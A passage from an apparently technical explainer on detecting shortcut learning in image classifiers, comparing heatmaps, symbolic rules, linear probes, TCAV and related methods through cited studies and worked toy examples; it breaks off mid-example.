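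### The right object, the wrong property

A heatmap can also highlight the right object while the network uses the wrong property of that object. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduces the CLEVR-Hans dataset to show this. The dataset's computer-generated scenes contain simple objects such as cubes, spheres and cylinders, and a scene's class depends on its combination of objects. For some classes, the training and validation pictures also have a confounder, such as a colour that always goes with the class. In the test pictures, the confounder no longer always goes with the class.

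Suppose a class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is always grey in training. One network learns to detect a large cube, and another learns to detect a large grey cube. Even a perfect heatmap would highlight the cube for both networks, because the shape and the colour occupy the same pixels. A symbolic explanation, such as a rule, can distinguish "large cube" from "large grey cube".

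The dataset comes in versions with three and seven classes. Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images, according to the technical appendix of *Right for the Right Concept*. Stammer and colleagues found in their experiments that symbolic explanations could identify confounders that heatmaps alone could not.

But they built a new network for this purpose, which separates a scene into objects, describes each one by its properties, and then classifies the scene from those descriptions. Colour is one of those properties, so it is available as a symbol. Rules extracted from an ordinary convolutional network would show the problem only if some kernel responded specifically to grey cubes and its name mentioned the colour. If the available names were all objects, the kernel would be called "cube", and the rule would be as misleading as the heatmap.

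Symbols make a shortcut easier to see, but they don't stop a network from taking it. Stammer and colleagues confirmed that networks that use symbols can rely on confounders just as ordinary networks do.

The copyright tag is the opposite case, because a labelling method's vocabulary may not include it. A heatmap needs no vocabulary, so it still highlights the corner, and a person who looks there can read the tag.

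### What happens when nobody knows the shortcut?

These cases favour one method or the other because the researchers already knew, or soon saw, what was wrong. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three shortcuts in training pictures: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The models had to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to every picture in the "pre-puberty" class.

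To check that the networks had learned the shortcuts, the researchers added the signal to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class paired with the signal. They classified a network as biased if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They then tested three types of explanation:

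- heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation;
- TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures;
- influence functions, which rank the training pictures by how much each one affects the network's error on a given picture.

For heatmaps, they measured similarity with SSIM, a score that is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives their results for the tag. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

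| Heatmap method | Biased network's map vs ideal map, hands / dogs | Normal network's map vs ideal map, hands / dogs | Biased vs normal network on untagged pictures, hands / dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.64 |

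On tagged pictures, heatmaps highlighted the tag for both the biased networks and the normal ones, even though the normal networks ignored the tag when deciding. For dogs, the normal network's plain gradient map was even closer to the ideal map than the biased network's. Someone who saw only the normal network's map would wrongly conclude that the network relied on the tag.

Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag most clearly in biased networks, but it also highlighted the tag in normal ones. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that maps of this type hardly depend on the weights in a network's higher layers. Such a map would highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the higher layers used it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than guided backpropagation.

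The last column simulates a user who has only untagged pictures, and Adebayo and colleagues take it as evidence that heatmaps don't reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. But most figures in that column are around 0.4, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps differed. The difference may not mean much, since two normal networks trained separately might also give different maps. Someone checking a real network also usually has no normal version to compare it with.

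#### The user study

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants learned in advance which shortcuts a network might have, and the others did not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told / told | Biased network, not told / told |
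|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| None | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

Only the people who had TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the biased network. People without a warning gave it a 4 with no explanation and a 3, the middle of the scale, with any of the three methods, so the explanations helped them a little. With influence functions, people rated the normal network no higher than the biased one, so that method seems to have made them warier in general.

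### Can a machine read the heatmaps better?

Shea Cardozo and colleagues object to these measurements in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. SSIM applies only to images, so it can't compare a heatmap with a list of concepts. It can also mislead when used on heatmaps. In one demonstration, the biased and normal networks' maps had a similarity of 0.991 on untagged pictures when the maps were ideal and 0.996 when they were pure noise, so the score hardly distinguished ideal maps from noise.

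Their alternative replaces the user with a classifier. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to teach the classifier to recognise biased networks, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share it classified correctly, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

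The pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple drawn shapes. The artefacts were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture.

| Pictures and artefact | Heatmaps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
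| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

For 3dshapes, heatmaps could almost always be used to identify the biased networks, even when the pictures had no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of shortcut information that people can't perceive.

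This corrects the claim that heatmaps on clean pictures contain no warning, but it doesn't help much with an unknown shortcut. The second classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers, and half of those networks had the artefact it would have to detect. Someone with a single hospital network and no idea what might be wrong with it has nothing to train such a classifier on.

Neither study tested extracted rules. The concept method in the table is the most similar, since it describes each picture by a short list of properties, much as a rule does with its literals. It scored below heatmaps in five of the six rows, and the exception is within the margin of error. Cardozo and colleagues attribute this partly to a few concepts holding much less information than a heatmap. That disadvantage matters more to a trained classifier than to a person, who can read a list of concepts but can't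 use faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels.

VisionLogic's human study doesn't show how rules compare with heatmaps, because it tested marked regions rather than rules and had no heatmap group. In a direct test, researchers would plant the same shortcuts, give extracted rules to some people and heatmaps to others, and ask everyone which feature the network relies on. The person who names the kernels would also have to be unaware of the shortcut, because otherwise the names could reveal the answer.

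### A marker that isn't there

A small experiment gives a more hopeful result for untagged pictures. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from cars using 300 pictures of each. A second network was trained on the same pictures, but with a white square of five by five pixels in the top left corner of every car picture. The second network was right on 98% of test pictures with the marker but only 63% without it. The first network scored 83.5% with the marker and 86.5% without it.

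Birchfield then checked how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the marker's square:

| Network | Test pictures | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | with marker | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with marker | with marker | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with marker | without marker | 56% | 92% |

The square covers about 2.4% of the picture, so 92% is far above chance. Anyone who looked at a dozen of these maps would wonder why an empty corner affected the network's output. The network may have treated the missing marker as evidence for "cat". This fits the 63% accuracy, which is what a network would get if it classified all the cats correctly but labelled about three quarters of the cars as cats. In a rule set, the same strategy would appear as a negated literal, such as "if not kernel 12, then cat".

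The result seems to conflict with the study by Adebayo and colleagues, but they didn't test Grad-CAM, and Birchfield's shortcut was unusually easy to find. It was in the same place on every car picture, and the network had few pictures to learn anything else from. The table has no figure for the ordinary network on pictures without the marker. That network's 0% on marked pictures makes a general preference for that corner unlikely, but doesn't rule it out. According to the preface, an AI model wrote most of the book. The experiment used one network of each kind, and the finding needs repeating on larger networks, with markers that vary in position.

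### Shortcuts without a location

Some artefacts affect the whole picture. One hospital's scanner might produce slightly blurred images, or one photographer's camera might give everything a yellow tint. If a network uses the tint, a correct heatmap has to spread its values over the picture or concentrate them where the tint is easiest to detect, such as on a white wall. The reader would notice nothing in a spread-out heatmap, and would suspect the wall rather than the tint in a concentrated one. SpRAy would also have trouble, because the heatmaps would have no bright spot in common.

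In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, none of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background. TCAV also performed poorly, even when the user tested for blur explicitly. The researchers expect ACE, which finds concepts by cutting pictures into segments, to find a tag but not a blur.

Rules might work better than heatmaps for detecting a tint. A kernel that responds to yellowish areas has a large norm on tinted pictures, because the norm adds up its activations over the whole grid. The literal "kernel 12 is active" could then stand for the tint. The literal is hard to name, though, because a tint covers every object at once. A method that compares active regions with object masks would probably choose whatever object fills most of the picture. Someone who looks at the kernel's top ten pictures has a better chance of noticing that they are all yellowish. Blur is harder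 to spot by eye, and it may slightly lower the activity of many edge-detecting kernels without switching any of them off.

Someone who suspects that the model relies on a tint or a blur can test this without knowing where in the picture it appears. They can correct the colours of the whole picture, or blur a sharp one, and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Shortcut groups

With SpRAy, a person decides which groups of heatmaps show a shortcut. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) first try to separate the shortcut from the intended evidence by comparing the network with two others.

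In one experiment, the network learned to detect pleural effusion from chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately chose training pictures in which 90% of the patients with effusion were women and 90% of those without it were men. The method works as follows:

1. Train a reference network to detect effusion on pictures with equal numbers from each group, and another network to recognise the patient's sex.
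2. Make a heatmap from each of the three networks for the same X-ray, divide it into a grid, and rank the cells by brightness.
3. Use linear regression to remove whatever the reference network's ranking predicts from the rankings of the other two. Then measure the correlation between what is left of them.
4. Split that correlation into one contribution per cell, and keep the positive ones. This is the X-ray's shortcut map.
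5. Swap the roles of the reference network and the sex network to get a map of the intended evidence.
6. Find patterns that recur in these pairs of maps across many X-rays. The main experiments used eight patterns, which the researchers call shortcut groups.

A high correlation in step 3 means the network under test and the sex network rely on the same areas more than detecting effusion would explain. In the X-rays, the shortcut maps were brightest around the breast shadow and the lower areas outside the lungs, while the maps of intended evidence highlighted the lungs.

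The groups also helped locate mistakes. In a similar experiment on hair colour in face photographs, one group's ten most typical pictures included nine of men and eight of blond people, and the network got nine of the ten wrong. Across all five datasets, Achara and colleagues used the groups to pick the riskiest fifth of new pictures, which contained much more than a fifth of the errors.

Someone still has to suspect the shortcut and have labels for it, since step 1 needs a network that recognises it. A bright cell in a shortcut map can mean that both networks used that place, but it can also mean that both ranked it *lower* than the reference network would predict.

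Masking tests gave only partial support. When Achara and colleagues covered the cells with the most intended evidence, accuracy fell more than with random masks in almost every case. Covering the main shortcut cells often left accuracy the same or improved it, but the gap between the best and worst groups of pictures sometimes shrank and sometimes grew. The gap should have shrunk if the network relied on those cells for its shortcut. They note that masking also makes the pictures look unusual, so the test isn't conclusive.

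Results from one dataset are consistent with heatmaps having difficulty showing shortcuts that have no location. In pictures of lymph-node tissue, the shortcut was the medical centre that supplied them, and both kinds of map were mostly diffuse. This would make sense if the centres' slides differed in overall colour.

### Relevance for logical combinations

Symbolic XAI combines features of both approaches. Like a heatmap, it divides the network's score for one picture among parts of that picture. Like a rule, it can express "and" and "not". Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, start by splitting the score into one term $\mu_S$ for every set $S$ of features:

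$$f(x) = \sum_S \mu_S$$

The relevance of a logical formula is the sum of the terms for the sets on which the formula is true. For instance, "tag and not legs" is true on every set that includes the tag but not the legs.

One way to find the terms is to remove regions from the picture. The term for a single region is the score it produces by itself, and the term for a pair is what the pair adds beyond its two members. Take the network that answers "horse" if it detects a tag or legs, and suppose that its score is 1 for "horse" and 0 otherwise:

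| Regions left in the picture | Score | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Legs | 1 | 1 |
| Tag | 1 | 1 |
| Legs and tag | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

The relevance of "tag" is 1 − 1 = 0, because erasing the tag from a picture with legs changes nothing. A heatmap made by covering one region at a time would leave the tag dark. But "tag and not legs" has a relevance of 1, which shows that the tag would be enough if the legs were missing. FocaLogic can also find this kind of substitute.

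Schnake and colleagues give a similar example with a network that recognises emotions in faces. An ordinary heatmap showed that the mouth mattered most. Symbolic XAI also showed that the mouth had a large effect even without the eyes, while the combination of the two mattered less. So the network seemed to rely on the mouth alone rather than the whole expression.

The user can ask about any formula or search for the one that best matches the terms. The terms add up to the network's actual score, so they don't have the fidelity problem of a rule set that imitates the network, although a single short formula still leaves some of them out. The number of sets doubles with every region, so ten regions give 1,024 sets and 20 give more than a million. The terms also describe only one picture, and when they come from removing regions, they are open to the same doubts as any other test on a picture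 with missing regions.

The choice of features also limits what the formulas can express. If the features are regions, the grey cube is a single feature, so no formula can separate its shape from its colour. To separate them, someone would have to treat colour as its own feature and remove it by repainting the cube. They would think of doing this only if they already suspected that the colour mattered.

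## How do rules compare with probes of internal layers?

A heatmap can't isolate a property such as colour, because the property has no separate location in the picture. A probe can test whether the network's internal values contain information about that property. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on those values.

### Linear probes

Suppose someone wants to know whether a layer encodes the copyright tag. They collect pictures with and without tags, run them through the network and record the layer's values $h$ for each picture. They then fit a linear classifier to those values:

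$$P(\text{tag}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting the probe changes only its weights $w$ and constant $b$, not the network, which is why *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers. The probe's accuracy on new pictures shows how easily a linear classifier can read the tag from that layer.

Alain and Bengio mostly used probes to predict the class labels. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. But a later layer can't contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, because the network computes it from the earlier one. The later layers only make the information easier for a linear classifier to use, so when a probe fails, the information may still be there.

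A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

An ordinary probe ignores the network's output. TCAV, the concept method in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, takes it into account. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define it as follows:

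1. Collect pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their values at layer $l$.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, $v_C$.
4. For each picture $x$ of class $k$, measure how the class score changes when the layer's values $f_l(x)$ move slightly in that direction:

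$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

Here $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns layer $l$'s values into the score for class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\text{number of pictures } x \text{ of class } k \text{ with } S_{C,k}(x) > 0}{\text{number of pictures of class } k}$$

Any two sets of pictures give a direction, even if the "concept" pictures are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This removed a false result in which dots seemed to matter for zebras.

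The score counts only signs, so a concept that adds 0.001 points to every zebra picture gets the same score as one that adds five. At the last layer before a linear output, a single run can only give a score of 0 or 1, because the gradient there is the class's weights, which are the same for every picture.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on four networks they had trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers from pictures with a caption written at the bottom. The caption always matched the class for one network and was less reliable for the others. To find out independently of TCAV which cue each network used, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the network whose captions were always right. For cucumbers, the more important cue varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely followed these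 results. When 50 people saw heatmaps from two of the networks, they identified the more important cue 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

### A tag that the network encodes but doesn't use

Take a last layer with only two values: $a_1$ is 1 if legs are visible and 0 otherwise, and $a_2$ does the same for the copyright tag. The final layer computes the "horse" score as

$$s = 1\cdot a_1 + 0\cdot a_2 - 0.5$$

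and the network answers "horse" if the score is positive.

| Picture | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Probe's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs and tag | 1 | 1 | tag | horse |
| Legs only | 1 | 0 | no tag | horse |
| Tag only | 0 | 1 | tag | no horse |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | no tag | no horse |

A probe that checks whether $a_2$ is above 0.5 finds the tag with 100% accuracy, but the tag does not affect the answer because its weight is zero.

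TCAV gives the right result if the concept vector points along $a_2$ alone, because the vector is then $(0, 1)$ and the sensitivity is $(1, 0)\cdot(0, 1) = 0$. But suppose the tagged examples are all horse pictures and the random pictures show neither horses nor tags. The classifier can then separate the two sets equally well by legs or by tags, and the natural boundary uses both. The vector becomes about $(0.71, 0.71)$, the sensitivity is 0.71 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1, which would wrongly suggest that the model relies on the tag. Tagged examples should therefore include pictures without horses. Kim and colleagues took a similar precaution when they made their caption examples, by shuffling all pixels outside the caption.

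Extracted rules can be wrong in the same way. In the invented set of 1,000 pictures, a slightly high threshold on the tag kernel led to a false rule about legs, and the reverse can happen too. If the leg kernel misses the legs in 25 of the 500 horse pictures, the tag gives the better split by the Gini index (0.039 against 0.048 for the leg kernel, where lower is better). A decision tree would then split on the tag first and produce the rule "if tag, then horse", even though the network gives the tag zero weight.

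A literal gets into a rule only if it follows the network's answers. If half the horse pictures and half the others had tags, a probe would still detect the tag perfectly, but the tag wouldn't help a rule learner predict the network's answers. Rules therefore raise fewer false alarms than probes about information unrelated to the answer. They don't prevent false alarms about features that correlate with the answer, which include every likely shortcut.

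### Patient characteristics in chest X-rays

Medical researchers have argued about this. One study found that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and that a probe could read race from networks trained only to detect disease. It concluded that such networks probably use cues related to race in their decisions.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested whether the probe result supports that conclusion. They used two public collections, including CheXpert, which has 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients. They trained new final layers on four frozen networks to predict race. Two of the networks had not been trained on any medical images. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

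| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network can't have learned to use race to diagnose disease, yet the probe did just as well on it. Anyone who uses a probe to look for a shortcut should run the same two controls, which take little effort.

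Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease network used race or sex. They plotted the directions in which its features varied most and checked whether either attribute lined up with the direction that separated disease from no disease. They saw no obvious pattern for either. With statistical tests, they did find some associations, including one between Black patients and the score for pleural effusion. The network was also less accurate at detecting effusion in Black patients, even in a test set balanced for age and disease. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they warn that their plots could miss weak effects.

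#### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, went further by changing how strongly a network encodes a characteristic. Their method, ShorT, works like this for age:

1. Add a second output that predicts age, and train the network on age and disease together.
2. Vary the strength and direction of the age training. In one direction it makes the shared features encode age more strongly, and in the other it removes age from them. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings and trained five networks with each.
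3. Freeze each network and measure with a linear probe how many years off its age predictions are.
4. Measure how much the disease detector's rates of correct detections and false alarms change with age. This is its unfairness.
5. Check whether networks that encode age more strongly are also more unfair.

The less a model encodes age, the larger the age error, so a shortcut should appear as a negative correlation between age error and unfairness. For pleural effusion, the researchers also made two versions of the data, one with a stronger link between age and disease and one with the link removed.

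| Condition and data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, stronger link | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, skin pictures | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The clearest result comes from networks that encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the biased data. Someone with only the probe's reading couldn't have told the two groups apart.

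Acne is the counter-example. It is strongly linked to age, and the network encoded age strongly and was much worse at detecting acne in older patients. But changing the encoding of age didn't reliably change this unfairness, so Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut caused it, such as acne looking different in older people. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because a correlation of −0.18 counts as no shortcut and one of −0.22 as a shortcut, when both could easily reflect the same small effect.

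Brown and colleagues also define a shortcut more narrowly, as an effect of the characteristic that worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. The test covers a family of retrained networks, so it shows whether a training setup tends to produce a shortcut, not whether a particular deployed network has one.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that medical imaging models encode patient characteristics. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found information about age, race and sex in the last layers of networks for X-rays, eye scans and skin pictures. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a probe on a general-purpose X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 scans, and found that the probe predicted these characteristics better than the radiologists did. Given the control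 with random weights, such findings are little evidence of whether a model uses the information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine the difference between encoding and use in newer general-purpose models in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

#### Could rules have found these characteristics?

Extracted rules would probably miss a shortcut based on age or race. These aren't objects in a picture, so a method that names kernels by their overlap with objects wouldn't name one "age". The information may also be spread thinly over many kernels, like the tag in the earlier example that raised 20 kernels by 0.5 each. If each of those kernels also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1, a literal about one kernel gives the right answer only 60% of the time, while a linear probe that adds up all 20 is right 87% of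 the time. A probe is therefore much better at detecting this kind of shortcut, but only if someone thinks to test for the characteristic.

### Where in the network does a shortcut arise?

Researchers can probe any layer, whereas most rule systems read only the last convolutional layer. How much this matters depends on where in the network shortcuts arise.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured where shortcuts are located by training parts of a network on different data. They used three shortcuts: a handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures that correlated with the class, backgrounds that correlated with the type of bird, and a link between gender and hair colour in face photographs. They split each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained some blocks on data with the shortcut and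 the others on clean data, keeping the training in step so that nothing else differed.

Write $E_{cs}$ for the error on clean test pictures when the early blocks learned from clean data and the later blocks from data with the shortcut, and similarly for the other combinations. The early blocks' contributions are then

$$\text{encoding} = E_{ss} - E_{cs}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = E_{sc} - E_{cc}.$$

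Encoding is the extra error that the early blocks cause by offering the shortcut to later blocks that are ready to take it. Forgetting is the error that remains when the later blocks learn from clean data, because the early blocks have lost some of the intended features. Moving the boundary one block at a time gives each block's share of the total damage. For a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet training, the shares were:

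| Measure and shortcut | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, digit | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Encoding, background | 7% | 12% | 19% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Encoding, gender | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Forgetting, digit | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Forgetting, background | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Forgetting, gender | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

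No single block was responsible in any of the four network designs tested. The simple digit entered earlier in the network than gender did, and most of the forgetting happened at its end. With the digit, the ResNet's error was 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after training with the shortcut. Based on the shares in the table, training the final layer on clean data would reduce the 25.3% to about 9%, even if the earlier layers had been trained with the shortcut.

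#### What this means for rules from the last layer

In all the networks fine-tuned under these conditions, at least 82% of the encoding had happened before the final layer. ERIC and NeSyFOLD read the last convolutional layer, and a shortcut that affects the answer has to pass through it, so they can still detect the shortcut there. But by then several blocks have processed it, and the network may have merged the tag and the animal into one "horse" kernel. A probe at an earlier layer could show that the tag was separate there.

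The forgetting results are less favourable to extracted rules, because much of the damage is in the final layer's weights, which ERIC doesn't examine. If the final layer gives a good leg kernel little weight and relies mostly on the tag, that kernel can still appear in the rules and make the network look sound. When the final layer is linear, this is easy to check by comparing each literal with its kernel's weight for the class. NeSyFOLD discards the final layers, where most of the forgetting in these networks occurred, so its rules may describe a better classifier than the network they came from.

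### Probing with captions

A probe needs example pictures for every suspected shortcut. Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Caption-Driven Explainability*, tried to replace the pictures with captions by transplanting parts of a network into CLIP, which can compare pictures with text.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to tell handwritten fives from eights, with every five in red and every eight in green. They then ran the same pictures through the ResNet and CLIP's image encoder, and compared the grids of activations that each network's kernels produced. Where two grids were strongly correlated, they replaced CLIP's with the ResNet's, rescaled to fit. They gave the modified CLIP four captions describing the digits' shapes and colours, and measured how much the replacements changed each picture's match with each caption.

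Colour was the dominant concept at first, but shape became dominant after the network was retrained on grey pictures. A heatmap couldn't have shown the difference, for the same reason as with the grey cubes.

The method still depends on someone writing "red" in a caption. The transplant also covers at most 3,840 of the network's 22,720 activation grids, or 16.9%. It favours grids that resemble something CLIP already has, so a kernel for an odd artefact would be among the first left out. Koller and colleagues claim to find the concept that contributes most to the prediction, but the transplant omits the network's own final layer, so the test is closer to measuring what the network encodes. They tried it only on these coloured digits, where the shortcut was as strong as it could be.

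### Logical queries over concept vectors

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* combines probes with rules. It uses Logic Tensor Networks, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Each linear probe becomes a predicate, such as "striped", and the network's output becomes another, such as "zebra". A user can then write a rule and check how true it is of the network.

The example is a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and members of the horse family each learned from 150 pictures of the concept and as many without it. The user asks about the statement

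$$\forall x:\ \text{equid}(x) \wedge \text{striped}(x) \rightarrow \text{zebra}(x),$$

which means that the network classifies every striped member of the horse family as a zebra. Its truth value over 3,000 ImageNet pictures was 0.98.

That number means little without a count of the pictures that meet the condition, because an implication also counts as true when its condition is false. If only 60 of the 3,000 pictures showed striped members of the horse family and the network called none of them a zebra, the statement would fail on those 60 and hold on the other 2,940. A plain average would again be 0.98. Logic Tensor Networks use a generalised average, which can give failures more weight.

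A true statement of this kind doesn't establish reliance either. A network that recognised zebras by the savannah behind them would also satisfy it, as long as the zebras in the test pictures stood on savannah. The quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown striped coat, is a more informative example because it has stripes without the black and white colouring that usually goes with them. The network classified it as a zebra, so that colouring wasn't essential for that picture. The user could then add a rule that striped animals of other colours aren't zebras and retrain the network to satisfy it.

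For the horse classifier, it would be useful to test the statement "if tag and not legs, then horse" on pictures that have tags and no legs. A rule learner might never produce that statement, because so few training pictures are like this. A user can test it directly, but only after training a probe for tags.

### Finding a suspect and testing it

All these methods except rule extraction require someone to suspect a particular shortcut first. A probe also needs labelled pictures, though not always many. With 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered to a network's recognition of dumbbells, presumably because people were often holding the dumbbells, but someone had to think of testing for arms.

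Rules can reveal a possible shortcut that nobody had named beforehand, as the chest X-ray rules did with the collarbone kernels. But the rules identify it only by kernel number, so someone has to work out what the kernel responds to and may label it incorrectly.

The two methods therefore work well in sequence. If kernel 12 appears in a rule and the pictures that activate it most show copyright tags, a tester can collect 50 pictures with tags and 50 without, with horses and other subjects in both groups, and train a probe on the whole layer to detect tags. If the probe is much more accurate than kernel 12 alone, other kernels also carry information about the tag. Switching off kernel 12 would then be a poor test of whether the network relies on the tag, so the tester should erase the tag from the pictures instead.

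## Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

Besides erasing the tag from pictures, a tester can try to train the network to stop using it. If the tag then disappears from the extracted rules and the network does better on horse pictures without tags, this seems to confirm that the network had relied on the tag.

How much support the diagnosis gains depends on how likely the repair was to succeed even if the diagnosis was wrong:

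$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a tester thinks the diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, and a repair succeeds 80% of the time when it is right. If the repair would also succeed 60% of the time when the diagnosis is wrong, because almost any extra training helps, then success raises the probability that the diagnosis is right to only 57%. If the repair would succeed 10% of the time when the diagnosis is wrong, success raises the probability to 89%.

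### NeSyBiCor

Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use rules from NeSyFOLD to correct the network that the rules came from. Their method, NeSyBiCor, works as follows:

1. Extract rules from the trained network and name the kernels.
2. Have a person list undesired and desired concepts for each class. For "desert road", the undesired concepts were sky and building, and the desired ones were ground, sand and desert.
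3. Turn each concept into a list of numbers. For "sky", take the kernels that count in favour of the class and have "sky" in their names. Average each kernel's grid of activations over the ten pictures that activate it most, then average over the kernels.
4. Retrain the network with its usual objective plus a new term, which penalises grids that resemble undesired concepts and rewards grids that resemble desired ones.
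5. After every five passes through the training pictures, extract rules again and update the concepts' numbers.
6. After 50 passes, extract the final rules.

The new term is

$$L = \sum_i\sum_j\Big[\lambda_B\sum_{b\in B}\cos(r_{ij},r_b)-\lambda_G\sum_{g\in G}\cos(r_{ij},r_g)\Big],$$

where $r_{ij}$ is kernel $j$'s grid on picture $i$, written as a list. $B$ and $G$ are the undesired and desired concepts, and $\lambda_B$ and $\lambda_G$ set the strength of the penalty and the reward. The researchers made the penalty 50 times as strong as the reward.

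A person therefore identifies the biases before the correction starts. The lists show what that person considers sensible evidence, which may not be what the network relied on. For "kitchen", the undesired concepts were walls and cabinets, although cabinets are a reasonable sign of a kitchen.

The penalty also doesn't quite target the listed concepts. The cosine compares *where* two kernels are active, not what they respond to. Take a grid with only four positions, and a "tag" concept that comes from pictures with the tag at the lower left:

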